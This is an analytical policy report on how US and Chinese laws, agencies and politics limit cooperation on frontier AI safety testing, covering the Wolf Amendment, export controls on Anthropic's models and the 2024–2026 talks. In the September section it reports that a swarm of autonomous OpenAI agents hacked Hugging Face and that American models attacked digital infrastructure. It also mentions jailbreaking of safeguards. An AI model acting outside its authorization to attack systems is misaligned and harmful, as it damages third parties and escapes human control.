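# Domestic political constraints on US–China cooperation in AI safety testing

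## What cooperation in AI safety testing would ask of each government

The United States and China build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. A model that can write software and answer questions about biology may also help someone break into a company's network or design a pathogen, so developers and governments test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Cooperation in testing means that the two governments, or bodies they name, share test methods, test results or access to models. Distrust between the two countries limits such cooperation, as do laws, agencies and political disputes within each.

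The two governments have begun official talks but have not announced any arrangement on testing. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The American account of the Shenzhen meeting, from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), both stress human control over AI and mention no agreement on testing.

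### How a safety test works

A safety test, or evaluation, measures whether a model can do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. In a cyberattack exercise, for example, testers build a simulated company network on isolated computers and divide a complete attack into steps: find the machines, get into one of them, steal a password, use it to reach a better-protected server, and continue until the customer database has been copied. They give the model a goal, the software tools a human attacker would have, and a fixed amount of time or computing power, then leave it to work alone. Its score is the number of steps it completes, usually averaged over several attempts because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try.

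If a full attack takes thirty steps, a model that averages eight and a model that averages twenty-five both fail to finish it, but anyone who defends a network would want to know which one is about to go on sale. Counting steps lets testers track a model's progress before it can complete the attack. The count depends heavily on the test set-up. More attempts or better tools will raise it, and a simulated network that nobody is monitoring is easier to steal from than a real one. Two testing bodies that want to compare scores therefore need to know a good deal about how each obtained them.

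What testers can learn also depends on how much access they have to the model. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted model Mythos with added safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). A tester who ran the network exercise only on Fable might measure the safeguards and learn little about the model's underlying ability. Testers need the model with its safeguards off to measure that ability, and the protected version to find out whether the safeguards hold. For the second test, they would preferably also have an account of how the safeguards work, so that they can attack them as a determined intruder would.

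Testers sometimes want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that make up the model itself. With the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, study its internal activity, check whether retraining removes its refusals, and keep confidential tests hidden from the developer. Sharing the weights also gives testers a copy of the model that nobody can take back.

MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all Chinese models are open, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. American testers can therefore examine most Chinese models without asking anyone in China, but Chinese testers cannot examine the leading American models this way. In practice, most requests for access would come from China and need US approval.

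### Who tests and who decides

The main American testing body is a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies and has no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department also runs export controls, the rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, so the testers and the licensing officials answer to the same secretary. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and defends government networks, contributes classified knowledge of cyber operations, and the Energy Department's nuclear security arm tests whether models could help someone build nuclear weapons. The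 White House sets policy and chooses who represents the country, mainly Bessent in AI talks with China. Congress writes the laws and funds the agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and is the American centre's closest foreign partner, though Britain has no seat in the US–China dialogue.

China has no single counterpart to the American centre. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions, represents the country in safety exchanges. It does no testing itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from their developers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Foreign Ministry represents China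 abroad. The Ministry of State Security is responsible for intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security for policing, including cybercrime.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the result in both capitals as an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test a model are not the people who can commit their government. The argument is based on agencies' mandates, personnel and press reports, and the new dialogue has not run long enough to test it. Still, it gives both sides a practical reason to ask who would have to sign off on anything they might share.

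### Methods, results and access

Methods are the easiest to share. A method consists of a test's tasks, its scoring rules, the tools the model receives, and the score at which testers start to worry. Bessent described this kind of exchange on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The two governments would have to let their experts meet and talk in detail. The US would need White House approval for the meeting, the Commerce Department's consent for its own staff and, if a method is unpublished, a check against the export rules. China's Foreign Ministry can host a meeting, but according to the Asia Society it cannot direct the regulators and security ministries whose experts would have to attend. A company needs to agree only if the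 method is its own.

Much of the material is already public. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, with a system for grading risks that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from both countries in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category it tracked except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material, so the finding is better evidence of a common vocabulary than of what officials would now approve.

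Sharing a test could leak the ability it measures. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen lists the tasks that matter and scores them, and a developer can train a model to raise the score. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, concedes that the line between safety and capability is fine in places. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan proposes that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, but gives no way of measuring those percentages, so officials would have to guess. Where sharing looks too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides limit themselves to general approaches to testing. Even that may be hard for cyberattacks. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a benchmark for advanced cyber abilities and classified it because, according to Asia Society, published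 thresholds could expose how the United States attacks and defends networks. An American official could not describe that test to a Chinese counterpart without clearance from the security agencies.

Results are findings about a particular model, for instance that it completed 25 of the 30 steps or that a certain trick got past its safeguards. More people have a say over sharing these, including the developer, the testing agency and whoever classified the work. The developer cooperates with American testers voluntarily and can withdraw if they pass on what they learn. Since April 2024, the nuclear security arm of the Energy Department has tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The findings stay secret, but the partnership also produced a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions. The partners are sharing the method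 behind the filter with other companies, including Anthropic's competitors, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented the new executive order, so American results are now harder to see even within the United States. In China, developers submit their security assessments to the Cyberspace Administration, and a foreign request for them would presumably need the consent of that agency and the security ministries. A detailed result can reveal an unrepaired weakness, a company's commercial position and the limits of what the tester can detect. If officials cut it down to a sentence, the other side learns little that it could check or use.

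The incident channel agreed in September would carry only a narrow kind of result, warnings that something has already gone wrong. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The case for sharing at least some results is that leaders who hear nothing about the other side's testing will, Sheehan argues, assume there is none.

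Access to models is the hardest to arrange. The developer of a closed American model must agree to it, and the government can forbid it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable or Mythos without permission. Anthropic responded by taking Fable off the market. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still confined Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese tester with access could use the model's abilities or train a Chinese model on its answers (distillation), and a tester with the weights would have the model itself.

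Chinese researchers argue that nobody can seriously assess a system without access to it. They are right about testing, but Asia Society warns that in Washington the argument can easily sound like a bid for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to succeed, yet they would keep access off the agenda entirely, calling it "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from the analyst Paul Triolo. Because they support cooperation, their position is better evidence of the political limit than any hawk's objection would be.

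The two countries could still cooperate to some extent without access to each other's models. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country tests its own models for its own reasons and the two compare methods, so neither has to trust the other's promises. However, if the United States told China how it tests a closed model, China could not check the answer.

### What counts as a domestic political constraint

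A domestic political constraint is a limit that a country's own laws, institutions or politics place on what its government may share. Such constraints can look the same from outside as two other obstacles: distrust of the other country, and technical difficulty, where nobody yet knows how to share something safely.

In the spring of 2026 a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic may have feared what the model would be used for. The reason could equally have been technical, since it is hard to let people test a model's skill at breaking into computers without letting them use that skill. A few weeks later the export order added another reason to refuse, so a Chinese applicant would have received the same answer in July as in April. Anthropic now needed the US government's permission to grant access to Mythos, whatever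 its own view.

Distrust, technical problems and domestic constraints are separate obstacles to cooperation, and each requires a different change. Better experience of dealing with each other might ease the two countries' distrust. A secure site where visitors can run tests but take nothing away might solve part of the technical problem. A domestic constraint stays in place until someone with the authority to lift it does so, even if the other two obstacles have gone.

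The categories overlap. According to Asia Society, the stated worry behind the June order was that foreign adversaries might "jailbreak" Fable, or trick it past its safeguards. Distrust and a technical weakness thus motivated a legal constraint. That constraint also changed independently of the distrust behind it. The controls on Fable ended after about a month, which is hard to attribute to growing American trust in China.

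## How to tell a durable constraint from a passing one

The limits Congress placed on NASA's dealings with China in 2011 have lasted through three changes of president, while the controls on Fable were short-lived. Officials who want an AI testing arrangement to outlast the Trump administration need a way to judge in advance whether a limit is likely to last.

Four questions help distinguish a durable constraint from a passing one: who can undo it and by what act, whether both parties support it, whether it has survived a change of president, and whether the reason for it would remain if the leaders changed.

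### What each test measures

How many people must agree to lift a constraint depends on its legal form. A president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. An agency can reverse its own decision, although changing a formal rule usually requires public notice and comment first. Changing a statute requires a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes the bill.

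A constraint is more likely to last if both parties support it, because control of the White House and Congress changes hands. The best evidence of that support is a vote on the constraint itself, or prominent members of both parties defending it in public. A vote for a large spending law that contains the constraint is much weaker evidence, because members accept clauses they dislike to keep the government open.

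If a constraint outlasts a change of president, that is stronger evidence of durability when the new officials reviewed it and chose to keep it than when they simply didn't notice it. Cooperation can also end through neglect, as happened with the official US–China AI talks held in Geneva in 2024.

A constraint is more likely to last if it rests on something any successor would face rather than on one leader's tactics. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as attacks through software flaws that have no patch yet, also have military or intelligence value. He doubts that either country would give them up. If so, a president of either party would have a reason to keep some test results from China.

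The tests can give opposite results for the same limit. A president may be able to lift a limit with a signature but never want to, because both parties would call that weakness. Another limit may stay in statute long after the dispute that produced it has ended, because no one will make the effort to repeal it. Over a few months, the legal act that created the limit probably matters most, since Congress is unlikely to lift a limit that only it can remove in time for a summit. Over several years, the reason for the limit matters more, because officials who still believe in it can reimpose it in another form after it is lifted.

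### Adapting the tests to China

No rival party can take office in China, and Xi has led the country since 2012. Different tests are therefore needed there to judge whether a constraint will last, in place of whether rival parties support it and whether it survives a change of president.

China's nearest equivalent to party support in the US is agreement among the camps inside its bureaucracy. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum published after the May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes "security hawks" and "development boosters" at odds over Nvidia's H200 AI chips. China's leading AI firms wanted the chips, but Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials argued about dependence on American technology. A limit that both camps want should last longer than one that either would trade away.

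One can also look for a change of circumstances under the same leader, such as a thaw in relations or a new technology. Chinese positions can move quickly at such moments. Lee recounts that Chinese officials, under the same leadership throughout, first treated Anthropic's Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access, then came to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools and leave Chinese networks exposed to them.

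The legal act still matters, but the sign of a durable constraint is the rank of the body that issued the rule. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) describes a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, that awarded the Chinese side any improvement to technology developed in China, while an agreement with the United States promised to share such improvements fairly. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which negotiated the agreement, could not override the cabinet. China revised the regulation in March 2019, a year after the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization. A Chinese ministry's promise to share test results could also conflict with a cabinet regulation that the ministry cannot override.

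The test of whether the reason for a constraint would remain applies to both countries, but there is less evidence for China. China has no contested votes to count, and its officials seldom argue in public, so any judgment about whether a Chinese constraint is durable has to be more tentative.

### The Wolf Amendment

An appropriations rider is a condition in a spending law that bars an agency from spending money on a stated purpose. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), added one to the April 2011 spending law. He opposed cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses and, according to *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*, wanted Congress to authorise in advance any cooperation and any step towards it.

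The central wording has not changed since. NASA and OSTP may not use the law's money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any policy, programme, order or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorises it. The ban covers planning, so staff could breach it before any meeting takes place. The word "bilaterally" seems to allow meetings that include other countries. A second clause stops NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

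In 2011 the only way around the ban was a new law. The current version lets NASA or OSTP go ahead if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity poses no risk of passing China technology, data or other information with national or economic security implications. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to the FBI and the House and Senate appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with its purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. The committees cannot veto the activity. Still, it is hard to certify that a conversation about technology poses "no risk", and the official who signs must answer to the people who set the agency's budget.

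OSTP came into conflict with the original rider within a month. Between 6 and 10 May 2011, its director, John Holdren, opened and closed a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister and spoke at the broader Strategic and Economic Dialogue run by the Treasury and State Departments. OSTP also hosted a dinner for the Chinese guests. It put the total cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

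Wolf asked for a ruling from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Armstrong (2011) told a House subcommittee that GAO had found OSTP in violation of both the rider and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided. OSTP argued that the rider was unconstitutional, but did not deny that it covered the agency's meetings. GAO declined to consider the constitutional argument, saying only a court could decide it.

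Three weeks before GAO ruled, the Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) sided with OSTP. It argued that the president alone conducts diplomacy and chooses who will do it, and that Congress cannot take this power away by attaching conditions to funding. It applied this argument to staff preparation, travel, translation and even small gifts. But it accepted that Congress may forbid non-diplomatic work, including work to carry out agreements already made. For example, Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's part in a conference of American businesses on meeting energy efficiency benchmarks, even if OSTP had negotiated those benchmarks with China.

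GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the rider, so the conflict between the two opinions was unresolved. But Congress could cut an agency's budget even if the agency won the constitutional argument. In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut OSTP's budget from $6.6 million to $3 million. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* quotes Wolf's subcommittee complaining of the office's "disregard" for the ban.

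The rider remains and still covers OSTP. It is section 526 of the spending law that funded the government until the end of September 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress then passed a stopgap lasting until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and stopgaps normally carry forward the previous year's conditions. *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the full-year bill that House appropriators approved in May, repeats the wording.

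Neither the law nor the bill names NIST in the Wolf Amendment rider, so the rider does not stop the American testing centre from talking to Chinese officials. Nor does it stop the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue. If OSTP's director joined Bessent's delegation, however, GAO's reasoning from 2011 would apply unless OSTP had certified the meeting first. A separate section requires the Commerce Department to tell the appropriations committees every quarter about any official travel to China, including by NIST staff, and its purpose. The same law funds NIST, so Congress could extend the rider to the testing centre by adding a name.

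The rider is probably durable, mainly because keeping it takes so little effort from members of Congress. Congress has to enact it again each year, but that cycle seems to protect it. A member who wants the clause out must start a fight over it, while a president who dislikes it must either sign the bill or veto the budgets of several departments. The Senate passed the current law by 82 votes to 15, according to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), but this is weak evidence that both parties support the rider, because the law covers a great deal besides NASA and China. The rider has outlasted Wolf's time in Congress and three changes of president, and its exception now reflects a fear of losing technology as well as the original concern with human rights. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes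 an event where officials were still debating repeal almost 15 years on.

A proposed rule from the White House budget office would impose a similar limit, but on a weaker legal footing. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of Washington Post reporting, describes the rule as in effect extending the Wolf Amendment to all federal agencies and federally funded scientists. While it lasts, the stopgap prevents the budget office from applying the rule. If the rule does take effect, it will apply to many more people than the Wolf Amendment does, but a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

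If Congress did add the testing centre to the rider, the Justice Department's reasoning would still let the president send the centre's staff to explain American test methods to Chinese counterparts, because that would be diplomacy. The same reasoning would allow talks about an emergency. In 2011 OSTP asked whether Holdren could meet Chinese experts about the nuclear crisis in Japan, and the lawyers had no doubt that he could. A standing programme in which each side ran the other's tests and exchanged scores would be harder to defend, because it would look like carrying out an agreement. If officials relied on the rider's exception to use the new incident channel, they would have to give 30 days' notice of a warning that might be needed within hours.

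A ban on federal funding would restrict cooperation on AI testing less than it restricts cooperation in space. NASA runs its own missions, so Congress can stop its cooperation by cutting off the money. Private companies own the leading American models, and a rider on federal funds does not bind a company spending its own money. It would not stop privately funded experts either. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts twelve rounds of AI talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since October 2019, through two changes of president. Those experts can compare ideas about testing, but they have no authority to hand over a government's test results.

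### The Science and Technology Agreement

The agreement that OSTP was helping to carry out in 2011 is older than the rider. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It sets general terms for cooperation without requiring any particular project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements accompany it, in fields that include standards and measurement, NIST's line of work. The agreement is not a treaty, so the Senate does not have to approve it. For decades the two governments extended it, usually for five years at a time, most recently under Trump in 2018.

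That routine broke down in August 2023. The Biden administration and China extended the agreement for six months, extended it again in February 2024, and let it lapse on 27 August 2024. They signed a renewal on 13 December, five weeks before Trump returned to office. According to Beijing Review, the renewal runs for five years from the date of the lapse. The Washington Times (2024) reported that some members of Congress had asked the State Department to stop negotiating until after the inauguration.

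Critics of the U.S.-China science and technology agreement think China has gained more from it than the United States has. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to joint projects, and that China had commercialised them with no commercial benefit to the United States. China also reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed. Supporters reply that the agreement obliges nobody to cooperate and gives American scientists access and some protection in China. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits it with major advances in health and environmental technology.

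The Biden administration kept the US–China science and technology agreement by narrowing its scope. The State Department said the new version covers only basic research and does not support work on sensitive new technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. Beijing Review lists climate, oceanography, geology, and influenza and air quality data among the fields still covered, and AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among those excluded. According to China IPR, the agreement now applies only to cooperation between governments, and American agencies must first clear projects within their own government. The South China Morning Post also reported that several US agencies would review current and future projects more closely.

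The exclusion may not cover safety testing. Measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack differs from developing the model, and an American official could try to include an exchange of test methods as basic research on measurement. But the official would have to persuade the other agencies in the review, and a good test can also help a developer improve a model, so a separate arrangement would be easier to defend.

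The agreement outlasted Trump's return to office. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) still placed it within a "narrower but continuing framework" for scientific cooperation. This is evidence that China considers the agreement still in effect, but it doesn't show how much work is done under it. China IPR noted press reports in April 2025 that the US State Department would close the office responsible for such agreements, which could leave this one in force with hardly anyone to run it.

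For AI testing, the more important question is whether the exclusion of AI will last. It looks durable, even though the two governments could remove it without a Senate vote by amending the agreement, much as they did in 2024. Biden's officials accepted the exclusion, and the members of Congress who objected to the renewal wanted less cooperation, not more. The reason for the exclusion, rivalry over the technologies that both countries consider most valuable, does not depend on who leads them. The terms have also survived one change of president, but this adds only a little evidence, because there is no public sign that Trump's officials tried to reopen them and failed.

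The agreement's long life is also a doubtful guide to how an arrangement on AI testing would fare. The agreement began when China was far behind in science and the United States wanted a partner against the Soviet Union. Over the following decades, it gained supporters in universities and government agencies who defended it when renewal was in doubt. An arrangement on AI testing would begin between rivals of roughly equal standing, with few such supporters. Under the old agreement, scientists were also expected to publish what they learned unless the two sides agreed otherwise, a dangerous default for tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the current term runs to its end, the agreement will next be up for renewal in August 2029, seven months after the next president takes office.

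## How much depends on the president: American policy from 2024 to 2026

Congress did not change the central wording of the Wolf Amendment between May 2024 and November 2026. In that period, the United States opened AI talks with China, let them lapse, and reopened them at a higher level. Congress voted on none of these steps, so they give a fair idea of how far a president can loosen or tighten cooperation without changing the law. The comparison is rough because AI also became far more capable, which gave both governments new reasons to talk.

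### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

The Biden administration held the first official US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society identifies the American leads as a senior director on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China and, like the two American offices, does not test models.

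Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials described open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition". The two sides announced no agreement on testing. Later in 2024 they agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but Biden left office before it took place.

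In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the talks of September 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It commits both leaders to a principle but includes no way to verify that either is following it.

The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's post both ended with the change of administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. NSC staff serve at the president's pleasure, and most leave when the president does. The talks lapsed because nobody in the Trump administration scheduled the second round. No treaty or statute required the administration to hold it, and no permanent office was responsible for arranging it.

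The Lima statement has lasted better than the Geneva channel, since a statement of principle needs no staff. Trump has not publicly disowned it, and in November 2026 Bessent described a broader version of the same idea. An exchange of test methods would be more like the Geneva channel, because it would need people who meet regularly, remember what the other side said last time, and know what its test scores mean.

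### No talks in 2025

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned them against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Vance mainly criticized regulation, especially Europe's, so the speech is stronger evidence of hostility to safety rules than of a decision to avoid working with China.

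The administration set out its China policy more fully in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race". It complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. To counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write AI rules and standards, it asked the State and Commerce Departments to push for rules that favour innovation and reflect American values. It also told CAISI to assess frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models, including how closely their answers followed the Communist Party's positions. It did not propose that American testers exchange findings with Chinese ones.

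The plan stated policy but did not legally bind the president. It did not forbid talks with China, and Trump did not have to amend it before he began them. Bessent later defended the talks by citing the plan's premise that the United States should lead in AI and spread its standards abroad.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments with its skill at finding software flaws. Beijing announced a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI as an outcome of the visit. Chinese scholars repeated this account. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says the two heads of state agreed to launch the dialogue.

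Washington gave the subject less prominence. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit as a set of gains for American workers, farmers and industry. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reported that AI was discussed only lightly. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Four months later, Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue in May but not formalised it.

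Bessent confirmed to CNBC during the visit that the United States and China were discussing guardrails for the most powerful AI models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said he did not think the two governments would be having these discussions if China were ahead. He also said the United States would settle on its own best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

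Both governments acknowledged an interest in talks, but the claim of a formal agreement came mainly from the Chinese side. Neither announced an arrangement on testing. Bessent's "best practices" could include test methods, but he was describing something America would teach, whereas in an exchange American officials would also listen to their Chinese counterparts.

### Washington, September 2026

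Relations were hostile in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge "groundless". At about the same time, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

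Officials went ahead with the talks anyway. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described them as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump had returned to office 20 months earlier. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier for economic affairs, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was now established and might meet again in two months. He had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

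Real incidents had prompted such a system. Lim and Kok write that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), adds that American models had attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico and that their developers were slow to find out.

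On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished the summit without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

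This is the best-documented step of the year, because each government published its own text and the two nearly match. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government promised a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November". Neither quoted passage mentions testing.

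The two texts differ on what to call the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz reported. The State Council wrote "AI" throughout the passage, so the Chinese text does not support the American claim. The difference could matter once the channel opens, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. If the term is taken literally, the channel would carry few reports today. Trump, however, uses it for AI in general. Officials who draft the channel's rules will have to specify which models and events it covers.

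A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the channel as something the United States would propose. As of mid-November, no official had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

The only public mention of testing was in Bessent's speech of 10 November. His remark about trading best practices described what he expected from future talks, and Beijing has not published a matching statement.

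### Shenzhen, November 2026

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua. Xinhua also reported that Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area where the two countries should cooperate more. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but Xinhua did not report what it would include on AI.

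Bessent told CNBC the next day, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, that the presidents had agreed more specifically that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua's account contains no such pledge, although Xi's words about human control are compatible with it. Both governments had confirmed the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but so far only the American side has reported the wider military pledge.

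BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence of a separate agreement, because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account supports the phrase. The same article reports Trump as saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not discuss a definition.

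Neither government's account of the meeting mentioned testing, though Bessent had raised the prospect nine days earlier. Neither account made clear whether the dialogue session due in November had taken place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders were friendly in public but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

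### Bilateral guardrails without global rules

Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while in Shenzhen, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He agreed to the incident channel at that same summit.

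These positions are more consistent than they first appear. Global rules would require negotiating with many governments, some of which already regulate AI heavily, and would probably apply to American companies' products. The measures Trump has accepted from China place very little burden on those companies. An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't delay releases. A pledge to keep humans in military decisions applies to armed forces. Bessent made a similar argument on CNBC when he said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

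By this reasoning, Trump would accept only some kinds of cooperation in testing. American and Chinese officials could compare how they set up a cyberattack exercise without slowing any American developer. But if the two governments agreed on a score above which neither would allow a model to go on sale, they would be regulating releases, and Trump would object to that for the same reason he objects to global rules. Bessent's phrase "best practices" fits the kind of cooperation Trump would accept.

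The administration's rationale also assumes that the United States is ahead. In May Bessent made American leadership a condition of holding talks, and in June he called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk facing the country (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If Chinese models caught up, the argument for talking from strength would fail, though officials could then make a different one, since a government that has fallen behind has more to learn from the other side's tests. Bessent came close to this second argument when he asked for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

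George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards Washington's "zero sum" view of AI as the main problem between the two countries, though he still expected them to cooperate on some common interests. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought an alert system would be easy to achieve but expected it to do little to reduce competition, partly because private companies were not involved.

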